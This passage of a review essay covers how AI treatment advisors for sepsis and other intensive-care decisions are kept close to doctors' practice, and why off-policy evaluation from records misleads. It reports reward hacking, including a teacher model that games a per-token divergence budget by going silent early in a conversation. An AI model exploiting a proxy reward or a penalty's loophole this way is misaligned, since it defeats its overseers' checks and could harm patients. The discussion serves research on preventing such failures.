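The teacher used most of its divergence budget on the first few silences. After that, the transcript was mostly empty messages, and a model trained to predict text predicts that such a pattern will continue, so each further silence added very little divergence. The researchers then doubled the conversation to 512 tokens without changing the total budget, which halved the divergence allowed per token. The teacher with a 10-nat budget was silent about as often as before, and the teacher with a 20-nat budget was silent more often. Anyone who monitored only the average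 divergence per token would have concluded that the longer conversations were closer to the reference.

Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total divergence from the reference. They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but could not find a strength that worked. Once the teacher found a rewarding enough strategy, the penalty was too small to matter. When the researchers raised it enough to prevent this, the teacher never learned anything useful.

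The same could happen in intensive care. A patient who receives a high dose of norepinephrine this hour will often receive one the next hour, so a reference that takes current doses into account will assign high probability to continuing an unusual treatment. An average limit of 0.1 nats per hour allows a total of 7.2 nats over three days. If the advisor can use the whole total on one decision, it can be certain to recommend a treatment that doctors choose about once in 1,300 cases.

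### Rare errors of enormous size

The earlier limit on how much a policy can gain or lose assumed that very large rewards are about as rare as under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) drops that assumption and treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed, as is common for financial returns, if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is not, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average proxy reward, a KL divergence from the reference arbitrarily close to zero, and essentially no improvement in true reward.

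Suppose that under the reference policy, the chance of a proxy reward above t is 1/t³. A new policy raises the chance of exceeding 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand. This adds more than 1 to the average proxy reward, but the new policy's KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.013 nats. Raising the chance of exceeding a million to one in a million instead would also add more than 1, with a divergence of about 0.00003 nats. Such small divergences would not be enough if the tail were light. If the chance of exceeding t were e^−t, either change would require a divergence of about 1 nat.

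The catastrophe in the title is the loss of any benefit from training. If the divergence is near zero and the true reward is light-tailed, patients would do about as well as under the reference. But if the true reward has a heavy tail of disasters, the same argument shows that a policy very close to the reference can do great harm.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result. If the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. Which result applies depends partly on how real reward models behave, so they scored tens of thousands of texts with two of them. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for texts with unusually high scores found only modestly high scores, on extremely improbable texts. Producing the highest-scoring of these texts 1% of the time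 would add about 13 nats of divergence from the reference and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out a heavy tail.

If the proxy's errors are light-tailed, something else must explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true reward. Suppose the proxy makes large errors only on mediocre answers, overrating some and underrating others. The highest scores then all go to overrated mediocre answers, so selecting harder for the score brings quality back to average, even though the errors are light-tailed and average to zero.

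A sepsis reward that counts only survival has two possible values, so it can't have a heavy tail. Any bounded reward prevents the failure, but imposing bounds can create a new error. For example, Kwa and colleagues write that a stock-trading program with capped rewards would have no reason to take huge losses into account. Errors that depend on the true reward seem a more likely problem in medicine, because the treatments with the least reliable estimates may be the ones doctors had good reasons to avoid.

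### Where the patient ends up

An advisor can stay close to doctors in every decision and still lead patients into conditions that doctors would have avoided. Suppose doctors take a risky action in 1% of decisions, the advisor recommends it in 2%, and taking it once leaves the patient permanently worse off. The divergence is 0.004 nats per decision, but the patient stays well for an average of 50 decisions instead of 100.

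Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a similar construction to show that penalties on action probabilities can't guarantee safety. Their proof covers KL divergence and a wide family of related measures. For any such penalty, however strong, there is an environment in which some policy scores higher than the reference on proxy reward minus the penalty but lower on true reward.

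They propose comparing occupancy instead, meaning the share of time each policy spends in each state, or in each combination of state and action. They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ μ(s,a)² / μ₀(s,a) − 1

where μ is the new policy's occupancy and μ₀ the reference's. This makes rare behaviour much more expensive. If a policy spends all its time on something the reference does a tenth of the time, the KL divergence is 2.3 and the chi-squared divergence is 9. If the reference does it a thousandth of the time, they are 6.9 and 999.

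Constraining chi-squared divergence also limits the damage from heavy-tailed errors. If rewards have a finite standard deviation σ under the reference, no policy can raise the expected reward above the reference's by more than σ√χ². The shift in probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand has a KL divergence of 0.013 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 1,000.

Total variation distance is a worse constraint than KL because it measures how much probability moves, regardless of where it goes. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only actions that maximize the proxy become more likely, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the experts. In the earlier example of four treatments, a limit of 0.1 would let the advisor move a tenth of patients to D, the treatment with the badly overestimated reward. This would lower the true average reward from 0.17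 to −0.03.

Chi-squared occupancy comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the reference, and measure gains in standard deviations under the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r

provided the new policy never does anything in a state that the reference never does there. With r = 0.9 and χ² = 1, the proxy gain must exceed 0.44 before the formula guarantees any improvement. With r = 0.5, it must exceed 0.87. In practice, designers can rarely know r.

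Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in several simulators. In one, the policy sets insulin doses for simulated people with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the risk to health, while the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. The reference imitates an automatic controller tuned by the simulator's designers. In another, the policy sets the level of lockdown as COVID-19 spreads. The proxy leaves out the political downsides, and the reference imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and strategies that governments used. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, at the best penalty strength for each method. Higher numbers (closer to zero) are better.

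| Training method | Glucose control (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no further training | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −74.8 | −12.29 |
| KL penalty on states | −58.4 | −10.24 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states | −54.7 | −10.68 |
| KL penalty on states and actions | −48.9 | −11.73 |
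| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −47.6 | −11.17 |
| True reward, no penalty | −43.4 | −2.65 |

Without a penalty, training on the proxy did great damage. Penalties on actions prevented most of it but did not really improve on the reference. In the glucose simulator, a policy could give only slightly less insulin than the reference each time, yet glucose would move far outside the healthy range. Penalties on occupancy improved on the reference in both simulators. At best, they closed about 86% of the gap between the reference and training on the true reward in the glucose simulator, but only 21% in the pandemic simulator. Most of the improvement came from measuring occupancy instead of actions. The choice between KL and chi-squared mattered less, and KL on states did best in the pandemic simulator.

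Chatbot training usually treats a whole response as one action, so the distinction between actions and occupancy disappears. In that setting, chi-squared mainly made the results more reliable. Across five chi-squared runs, a language model judge preferred the trained chatbot to its starting point in 52% to 54% of comparisons. With KL, the range was 12% to 54%.

These results make the method look better than it would in practice, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty. At the strongest setting they tried in the glucose simulator, the chi-squared penalty on states and actions produced a score of −113, well below the reference's −72.6. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that designers can't tune a penalty this way when the true reward is unknown. They also found that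 policies trained with the method still entered situations the reference never reaches, where the guarantee doesn't apply. They traced this to too little training of the network that estimates occupancy, and more training reduced it.

Liu and colleagues propose assuming a correlation between the proxy and the true reward, then training the policy on whichever true reward with that correlation would give it the worst score. Their policies had better worst-case scores than the earlier method's and remained competitive on the true reward. But they trained for the worst case, and designers must still choose the correlation. In the glucose and pandemic simulators, Liu and colleagues detected no visits to situations the reference had not encountered, though they caution that their network may have missed some.

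### An imitator that asks for help

A better distance measure does not fix a reference that gives some probability to actions experts would never take. Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator itself so that it keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the experts and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any hypothesis assigns.

Suppose that under one hypothesis, doctors choose fluid alone 70% of the time, a low dose of norepinephrine 29% and a high dose 1%. Under another, the figures are 60%, 40% and 0%. The pessimistic imitator chooses these treatments 60%, 29% and 0% of the time, and asks a human for help the remaining 11%.

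A hypothesis stays in the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all more likely hypotheses. If designers set α below δ times the true hypothesis's initial weight, the true hypothesis has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never leaving the set. As long as it stays, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the experts do. The advisor's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the experts, so limiting the first also limits the second. The imitator therefore also gives zero probability to any action the experts would never take, and no finite limit on divergence allows the advisor to take it.

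The main drawback is that the system interrupts people to ask for help. If the hypotheses disagree completely, the imitator gives every action zero probability, and the system can't act without help. Requests become rarer with experience, and if you cube the probability of a request at each step, the sum over all time is finite. But the total number of requests could still grow without limit.

A more immediate problem is that nobody knows how to build this imitator for a realistic system. Several separately trained models might approximate the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where errors could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities.

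Another approach is to make the reward pessimistic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a KL penalty greatly improved results for language models trained on an ordinary reward model, but that models trained on a pessimistic version did better without the penalty. This suggests that designers can sometimes correct the reward instead of restricting the policy. In medicine, however, a pessimistic reward could rate a treatment poorly just because few doctors had tried it, which would again keep the advisor close to existing practice.

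### When a doctor reads the advice first

A doctor who reads each recommendation can stop some of these failures. Anyone reading the teacher's conversation would have noticed the silence, and a doctor may notice an absurd dose. The failure in the glucose simulator would be harder to catch because each dose might be only slightly lower than usual, and the harm would appear only after many doses. A doctor who checks one dose at a time can miss small changes that add up, just as a penalty on actions can. Showing the doctor the total fluid and vasopressor given so far, beside the usual totals for similar patients, might help.

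An advisor can also ask for help much more easily than a system that acts alone, because the expert is already at the bedside. When plausible models of doctors disagree about the woman's treatment, the advisor could recommend nothing and let the doctor carry out the original plan. But these may be the cases in which the doctor most wants advice.

Penalties on occupancy are harder to use in hospitals. Laidlaw and colleagues repeatedly ran each new policy in a simulator and compared the states it reached with those the reference reached. A hospital can't repeatedly test new policies on patients, and the states its patients reach would also depend on how much of the advice doctors followed. Without a good simulator, designers would have to predict those states from past records.

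## Why unusual treatment advice is hard to evaluate from medical records

Researchers usually estimate how patients would have fared under an advisor's recommendations by finding patients in hospital records who happened to receive what the advisor would have recommended, and giving their outcomes more weight. This works well when the advice is close to existing practice, but few patients match unusual advice, and those few may have differed from the others before treatment began.

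### Finding patients who were treated as advised

The standard method of off-policy evaluation is importance sampling, which Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain using sepsis. Each patient in the records gets a weight

w = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ)

where Π means a product over all the patient's decisions, aₜ is what the doctor did in situation sₜ, π is the advisor's policy and π₀ is the doctors'. The estimated value of the advisor's policy is the average of w times the patient's reward. A patient whose treatment was likely under the advisor's policy but unusual for doctors counts for a lot, because that patient stands in for many others whom the advisor would have treated in the same way.

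If the advisor always recommends a single action, it gives the doctor's action a probability of 1 when they agree and 0 when they don't, so one disagreement anywhere in the stay reduces the patient's weight to zero. Suppose 10,000 patients each have ten decisions, and doctors match the advice 80% of the time at each step, independently of the other steps. Doctors then follow the advice throughout for 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, of patients, which leaves about 1,074. If doctors match the advice 50% of the time, the share is 0.5¹⁰ and about 10 patients are left, each representing 1,024.

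If 30% of patients die, the standard error of the estimated death rate is about 1.4 percentage points with 1,074 patients and 14.5 points with 10. Peltan and colleagues designed their vasopressin trial to detect a difference of 5.4 points, which is too small to detect reliably with 10 patients. More records would help, but a team whose advice matches practice half the time would need about 1.1 million patients to get 1,074 whose care matched the advice at every decision.

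Real records give similar results. Gottesman and colleagues trained a sepsis policy and evaluated it on 3,855 patients, only 25 of whom had received the recommended treatment throughout. Even always choosing doctors' most common treatment in each situation, which is the closest to practice a policy can get if it always gives one answer, matched only 167 patients. Patients who matched the trained policy also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay includes fewer treatment decisions that could differ from the policy's.

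Most medical studies use *weighted* importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This keeps the estimate within the range of possible outcomes, whereas the unweighted estimates Gottesman and colleagues obtained were wrong by many orders of magnitude. But if one patient has nearly all the weight, the weighted estimate is close to that patient's outcome. Since most patients survive, a policy that almost nobody received will usually appear to save almost everyone. Researchers can check for this with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is roughly how many equally weighted patients would give an equally precise estimate.

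Confidence intervals can understate the uncertainty in evaluations of unusual treatment advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) evaluates its advisor with weighted importance sampling on 6,928 patients and calculates the interval by bootstrapping, which here means drawing 10,000 new samples from those same patients. Bootstrapping is a standard way to measure sampling error, but if only a handful of patients received the advised treatment, every new sample draws on those same few people.

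Another approach is to fit a model that predicts outcomes and use it to estimate how patients would fare under the new policy. This doesn't require patients whose treatment matched the policy's advice, but the predictions are guesses for treatments that doctors rarely gave. In tests by Gottesman and colleagues, such a model estimated the trained policy's value at about 70 on a scale where zero deaths would have scored about 50. Doubly robust estimators combine the two approaches by using weighted patient records to correct the model's predictions. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses one as its main measure. Where no patient received the advised treatment, no records can correct the error, so the estimate depends entirely on the model's prediction.

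### Reasons that the records omit

Even with many matching patients, the estimate can be wrong because doctors choose treatments based on factors that also affect survival. Researchers can adjust for those factors if the records include them, but otherwise the comparison is confounded.

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical measurements on record, but doctors at the bedside can see that half of them look much worse. Doctors give a high dose of a drug to 80% of the patients who look worse and to 20% of the others, and a low dose to the rest. The high dose lowers everyone's risk of death by five percentage points, from 50% to 45% in the sicker half and from 15% to 10% in the other half. Of the 500 patients who receive the high dose, 190 die. Of the 500 who receive the low dose, 110 die. The high dose prevents 5 deaths per 100 patients, but the records make it appear to cause 16. Importance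 sampling doesn't correct this error, because on the recorded measurements every patient had a 50% chance of either dose and so gets the same weight. Adding a million more patients to the records wouldn't correct it either.

Gottesman and colleagues met this problem when they compared their trained policy with some deliberately bad ones. Under one estimator, the best policy was never to give fluid or vasopressors. The only patients whose care matched that policy were those whom doctors had left untreated throughout because they were less ill. The trained policies had a related fault in that they recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm estimated that minimal treatment, which was almost untried in this group, might be better.

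End-of-life care can also make medical records misleading. When doctors decide that further treatment is futile, they stop the vasopressors, and the patient dies. The developers of the AI Clinician removed such patients from their data because those decisions no longer aimed at survival. They identified these patients indirectly, by looking for people who had received vasopressors, were off them when data collection ended, and died within 24 hours. If such patients remain in the data, even an advisor that imitates doctors can learn that very low blood pressure is a reason to stop vasopressors.

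No statistical test can establish that the records contain every relevant reason. Gottesman and colleagues recommend asking clinicians whether anything important is missing. Researchers can also test the advice directly. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) proposes changing a patient's measurements in controlled ways and checking the advisor's response against the sepsis guidelines. It argues that the usual measures show how well a system imitates doctors but can't show whether it follows clinical principles. Such a test could catch an advisor that lowers the vasopressor dose as blood pressure falls. It would be less useful for the woman's 100 ml of fluid, where the guidelines disagree.

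Keeping an AI advisor close to existing practice helps much more with the shortage of matching patients than with confounding. The constraint limits how far a confounded estimate can shift the advice, but the shift may still be in the wrong direction.

### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician, published in 2018, brought these problems to wide attention. Its developers trained it on 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other American hospitals. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps and assigned the patient at each step to one of 750 groups with similar measurements. For each group, the system chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, with a reward of 100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. The developers left out choices that appeared fewer than five times,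 so the system was limited to treatments doctors had used. They built 500 versions and kept the one with the highest lower confidence limit on its estimated value.

In the test hospitals, the AI's policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. The AI recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, whereas the doctors gave them 17% of the time, and it recommended less fluid on average. The developers suggested that early vasopressors might help by sparing patients excess fluid, and called for trials before anyone relied on the system.

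The AI's value of 84.5 is suspiciously high. The developers discounted rewards by 1% per step, so a patient who survives after a full 18 steps contributes 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or 84.3. The doctors' score fits this calculation, since 16.4% of the test patients died in hospital, which would give a value of about 56.6. The AI's score is what we would expect if nobody died. The middle half of the bootstrap estimates ran from 84.3 to 87.7, and the lower end matches the score of a single survivor with a full record. We would expect these results if a few survivors carried nearly all the weight in the estimate, though they don't prove that this happened.

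A policy with only one answer per situation would match few patients' treatment, so the developers assumed in their evaluation that the AI would choose its preferred action 99% of the time and each of the other 24 occasionally. This gave every patient some weight. But if doctors were equally likely to choose either action, a single disagreement would still make a patient count about 2,400 times less than one whose treatment matched.

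The other evidence for the AI Clinician was that mortality was lowest when doctors' doses were close to its recommendations and rose as the gap widened in either direction. A few months earlier, Gottesman and colleagues had shown why such a U-shaped curve is weak evidence. They plotted the same curves for their own trained policy, a policy that picked doses at random and one that never treated anybody. All three policies produced U-shaped curves, and the curves for vasopressors were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will seem to do best when doctors agree with it. Three of the AI Clinician's five developers also co-wrote this critique.

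Gottesman and colleagues also found that the recommendations depended on arbitrary choices. They sorted patients into 100 groups, trained a policy, and repeated the process with different random starting points for the sorting. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. If the woman's advisor had this fault, a different random starting point might have led it to recommend a different dose of norepinephrine.

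Jeter and colleagues published a critique of the AI Clinician online in 2019, and Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied that year with further details of their method in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Many researchers have since built on the AI Clinician. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) notes that they have consistently used the same data and the same definition of the problem, although later systems mostly replaced the 750 groups with continuous measurements. If several of these systems favour more vasopressor, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because any information missing from the data is missing from all of them.

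Even so, the AI Clinician's advice to give less fluid and start vasopressors earlier may well suit some patients, but the records could not establish this. Gottesman and colleagues recommend that researchers limit themselves to actions doctors have taken and policies similar to theirs. They write that nobody should expect an amazing treatment to be "hiding" in the data if no clinician ever tried it, because "AI is not magic". They think a more realistic aim is to help clinicians "mimic the best doctors at their best moments".

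### Distrusting untried treatments

Several methods build this caution into training. They modify Q-learning, which estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and choosing well afterwards. The advisor then recommends the action with the highest Q. Some estimates will be too high by chance, most often for actions with little data, and picking the highest one tends to select those errors. Experimenting would soon reveal these mistakes, but a system that learns only from old records can't experiment.

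Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) lets the advisor choose only among actions that a model of the doctors considers likely enough. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves every action available but lowers the estimates for actions that doctors did not take. In a common version, training adds this penalty for each decision in the records:

α [ln Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a₀)]

Here the sum runs over all possible actions, a₀ is what the doctor did, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two doses. The one the doctor gave has an estimated value of 1, and the other, which nobody tried, has an estimated value of 3. The penalty is 2.13α. If training reduces the second estimate to 1, the penalty falls to 0.69α. Good outcomes in the records can keep a dose's estimate high despite the penalty, but an untried dose has no recorded outcomes.

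*Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) compared CQL with DDQN, a widely used form of Q-learning without CQL's penalty. The study used records of 71,863 people with type 2 diabetes in Singapore, whose doctors chose at each visit among 13 options, such as raising a dose or adding a drug. CQL's recommendations matched the doctor's choice at 62.5% of visits, and DDQN's at 1.5%. The researchers also checked the recommendations against four safety rules, such as not starting metformin in patients with very poor kidney function. CQL's recommendations followed each rule at least 98.7% of the time, while DDQN's rates ranged from 88.1% to 94.3%.

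CQL also had a better estimated effect on health, scoring 3.7 against −3.1 for DDQN and −6.7 for the doctors. These scores are much less reliable than the safety results. Patients averaged about 18 visits, and at 1.5% agreement, only about one patient in 4,400 would have received the treatment DDQN recommended on both of two given visits. The records therefore contain almost no information about how patients would fare if they followed DDQN's advice. The safety results avoid this problem because checking a recommendation against a safety rule doesn't require knowing what would have happened to the patient.

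The drawback of CQL's caution is that it reproduces doctors' hesitation to intensify treatment. Doctors changed nothing at about half of the visits where blood sugar was above target, which Nambiar and colleagues suggest could reflect short appointments or lack of expertise. Doctors intensified treatment at 40.3% of the above-target visits, and CQL recommended doing so at 37.8%. When the researchers made rare actions more common in the training data, CQL recommended intensifying treatment at 76.1% of these visits, and the estimated effect on health improved to 5.7. However, agreement with doctors fell to 41.3%, so the evidence for the improved estimate was weaker.

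For sepsis, Nambiar and colleagues report results for versions of CQL but not for DDQN. With the penalty at full strength, CQL scored 0.175 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.095 for doctors. Although CQL estimates values conservatively, it chose the doctors' combination of doses only 30.1% of the time. At that rate, about six patients in a million would have received the doses it chose at every one of ten decisions.

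The strength of the penalty also matters, and designers often choose whichever value scores best. Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing with End-to-end Recurrent Q-learning*, used CQL to recommend both norepinephrine and vasopressin. They tried several ways of representing the doses and picked the best α for each on validation data. For several designs, the best value was zero, which turns CQL back into ordinary Q-learning. Those models recommended vasopressin between 92% and 100% of the time, while another of their models recommended it 12.4% of the time and clinicians gave it 38.8% of the time. Zou and colleagues report gains of over 15% in "survival improvement probability", which is the share of the model's estimated values that exceed the clinicians' average, minus 50%, and not a fall in deaths.

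### Changing only a few things

A KL penalty limits how far an advisor moves from practice but not which parts of practice it changes, so the new policy may weigh every patient characteristic slightly differently. Relative sparsity allows only a few differences. Weisenthal, Thurston and Ertefaie (2022), in *Relative Sparsity for Medical Decision Problems*, describe a doctor's policy by a list of weights, one for each characteristic, which together give the probability of treatment. They then look for new weights that increase the reward, with a penalty proportional to the absolute difference between each new weight and the doctors' own. This penalty tends to leave most weights exactly as they were and to change only those that raise the reward most.

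The method was tested on about 4,700 intensive-care patients whose mean arterial pressure had fallen below 60 mmHg. The decision was whether to give a vasopressor 15 to 30 minutes later, and the reward was the blood pressure at the end of that period. Changing the weight on just one of nine characteristics, current blood pressure, raised the estimated final pressure from 57.5 to 59.9 mmHg.

Oddly, the new policy gave blood pressure almost no weight, whereas doctors were more likely to treat patients with lower pressure, as one would hope. With no penalty, the policy would have favoured treating patients with higher pressure. Weisenthal and colleagues suspect confounding, because patients with sepsis may start with lower pressure and respond less to vasopressors than patients who are bleeding, and the data did not separate the two groups. They also point out that a reward based only on blood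 pressure ignores survival and the drug's side effects.

With only one change to examine, a doctor could see at once that something was wrong, but might miss the same error if it were spread across nine weights. In exchange, the method is less flexible, since it needs a policy simple enough to write as a short list of weights, and this version handles only one yes-or-no decision. Changing only a few weights also doesn't guarantee small changes in treatment, because one large change to an important weight could alter the advice for most patients.

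### Recommending what most doctors do

The simplest answer is to recommend the treatment doctors most often choose for similar patients. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* uses a decision tree to sort patients into groups that doctors treat alike. The advisor then offers the group's most common treatment, or its two or three most common, each with a probability proportional to how often doctors choose it. Unlike pure imitation, this method drops the rarer choices.

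The table gives the results for sepsis. The value would be 100 if every patient survived and −100 if every patient died, so the doctors' 71.6 corresponds to a death rate of about 14%.

| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' actual practice | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common choice | 74.1 | 64 |
| Two most common choices | 74.6 | 278 |
| Three most common choices | 75.1 | 629 |
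| BCQ | 83.0 | 19 |
| CQL | 67.3 | 6.5 |
| Deep Q-learning, no constraint | 89.3 | 1.7 |
| Random choice | 97.9 | 1.6 |

Choosing treatments at random has the best score, equivalent to a death rate of about 1%. This result is implausible, and it comes from an effective sample size of only 1.6. Unconstrained Q-learning's score of 89.3 rests on hardly more evidence, but without the random policy for comparison, a reader might have mistaken it for a major improvement. BCQ and CQL were designed to stay close to the data, but their effective sample sizes are also too small to support a conclusion.

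The common-choice policies have far more support in the data, but their gains are small. Over 50 random divisions of the data, the middle half of the estimates for the single most common choice ran from 66.8 to 82.9, which includes the doctors' score. With the three most common choices, the range was a more encouraging 73.7 to 76.6. Following the majority could plausibly help if some of the variation among doctors is error. It could also hurt if doctors made rarer choices for good reasons that the records omit. The method assumes there are no such reasons.

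An advisor of this kind can't recommend a treatment that only a minority of doctors have discovered to be better. The researchers tried to reduce this limitation by choosing, from the three most common treatments, the one with the best average outcome in the group. The estimated value rose to 85.3, but the effective sample size fell from 629 to 6.9. Even a choice among three common treatments is nearly impossible to evaluate if it differs often enough from what doctors did.

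### Starting vasopressin earlier

The vasopressin model from the OVISS study is easier to evaluate, because it makes only one kind of recommendation and many doctors already do what it recommends. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained it on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. They evaluated it on 628 more patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 others. All the patients had septic shock and were already receiving norepinephrine, and the model recommended each hour whether to add vasopressin.

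In the outside hospitals, the model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. The model recommended starting it a median of 4 hours after shock began, and doctors started it after a median of 5, but these medians describe different groups of patients. The model differs from doctors more in who receives the drug than in when they receive it. In one of the three outside databases, the model recommended starting it an hour later than doctors did.

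When doctors followed the model's recommendation, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower after adjustment for recorded differences between patients (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The odds of needing a kidney machine were also lower. Three simpler rules, such as starting vasopressin once norepinephrine passed 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute, did worse than doctors' usual practice. This evidence comes from over 10,000 patients in hundreds of hospitals and is much better than the evidence for the AI Clinician.

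The result still doesn't prove that the model saves lives. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that an unrecorded variable could explain the whole result if it were linked to both following the model and survival by a factor of about 1.46. Links that strong are plausible in intensive care. The model's inputs didn't include where the infection was or how soon doctors had removed its source, for example by draining an abscess. Kalimouttou and colleagues also raise the possibility that doctors who start vasopressin early watch their patients more closely.

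The researchers ran two checks for hidden bias, looking for associations that should not exist, and found none that was statistically significant. However, the main result lost statistical significance when they used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, when they weighted every part of the reward equally, and when they discounted future rewards by 5% an hour instead of 1%. If giving vasopressin at the right time really affects survival, that effect shouldn't depend on the length of the time steps used in the analysis.

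Most patients for whom the model recommended vasopressin never received it, so the evidence for treating them comes from other patients whose doctors saw a reason to start it. A randomized trial removes that difference by assigning treatment at random. Peltan and colleagues designed a trial that randomizes patients to start vasopressin at one of two norepinephrine doses, one below and one above the model's median.

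## What is lost when practice itself is wrong

Requiring an AI advisor to stay close to expert practice limits the good it can do as well as the harm. How much good is lost depends on how often experts are wrong and whether the advisor could find out where. The best evidence on how often they are wrong comes from randomized trials of treatments that doctors were already using.

### How often established practice fails

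A medical reversal occurs when a trial finds an established practice to be no better than an earlier or lesser form of care. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) counted reversals in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. The journals published 3,017 randomized trials of medical practices in those years, and 1,644 of them tested practices already in use. Of these 1,644 trials, 415 had negative results. The paper excluded 19 of those because they were contradicted by a systematic review, which combines the evidence from many studies. The remaining 396 reversals are 13% of all the trials and 24% of the trials of established practices.

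National guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke. In a 2009 trial of about 2,500 patients, 10.0% of those who wore the stockings developed clots, compared with 10.5% of those who didn't. Adverse events were more common with the stockings (5% against 1%). In 2008, an advisor that copied stroke doctors or followed the guidelines would probably have recommended the stockings.

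The 24% figure can't be applied to medicine as a whole, because researchers are more likely to test practices they already doubt, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. A single trial can also mislead. Systematic reviews confirmed 53% of the reversals and were inconclusive on 28%. Herrera-Perez and colleagues found no review for the rest. The rate also varies between fields. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices (13%) in leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018.

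Most reversals call for doctors to stop doing something, and an advisor that recommends stopping incurs only a small KL penalty. But the advisor must first learn that the practice doesn't work. Trials established that, not hospital records, which can be misleading. By the 1990s, hormone therapy after menopause was among the most commonly prescribed treatments, and observational studies had suggested that it protected the heart, probably in part because the women who took it were already healthier. After a large trial, its investigators advised against using hormones to prevent chronic disease. An advisor trained on women's outcomes in the 1990s might have recommended hormones even more often than doctors did.

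Variation between doctors is weaker evidence of error. In records from more than 200 hospitals, when doctors added vasopressin, a quarter of the patients were receiving less than 0.17 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute and another quarter were receiving more than 0.69. Some of that fourfold range reflects differences between patients. Even where it reflects doctors' habits, an advisor that removed the variation would help patients little if the choices are about equally good.

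### Learning from patients instead of experts

An advisor that learns from experts' judgements will also miss what they miss. Radiologists grade arthritis of the knee from X-rays, on a scale doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. One explanation is that the extra pain comes from causes outside the knee, such as stress. In 2021, researchers tested another explanation, that the X-rays show damage the grades leave out.

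Researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 people to predict how much pain each patient reported, then tested it on 1,295 other people. Black patients in the test group had pain scores 10.6 points worse, on a 100-point scale, than other patients. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of that gap, and the network's predictions accounted for 43% (95% confidence interval 33% to 56%). A network that reproduced the radiologists' grades exactly would also have accounted for 9%.

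The improvement also depended on whose X-rays the network was trained on. Networks trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grades did, while those trained on equally large mixed groups explained 4.9 times as much on average.

Even so, the predictions explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grades, and the researchers couldn't tell which features of the image the network was using. They calculated that using the network's score instead of the grade would double the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery, from 11% to 22%. They could not determine from the data whether surgery would relieve those patients' pain.

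Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, looked for mistakes in how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. They trained a model to predict each patient's risk and compared its predictions with the doctors' choices. The doctors tested many patients whom the model rated as low risk, and those patients did not benefit. The doctors also left many high-risk patients untested.

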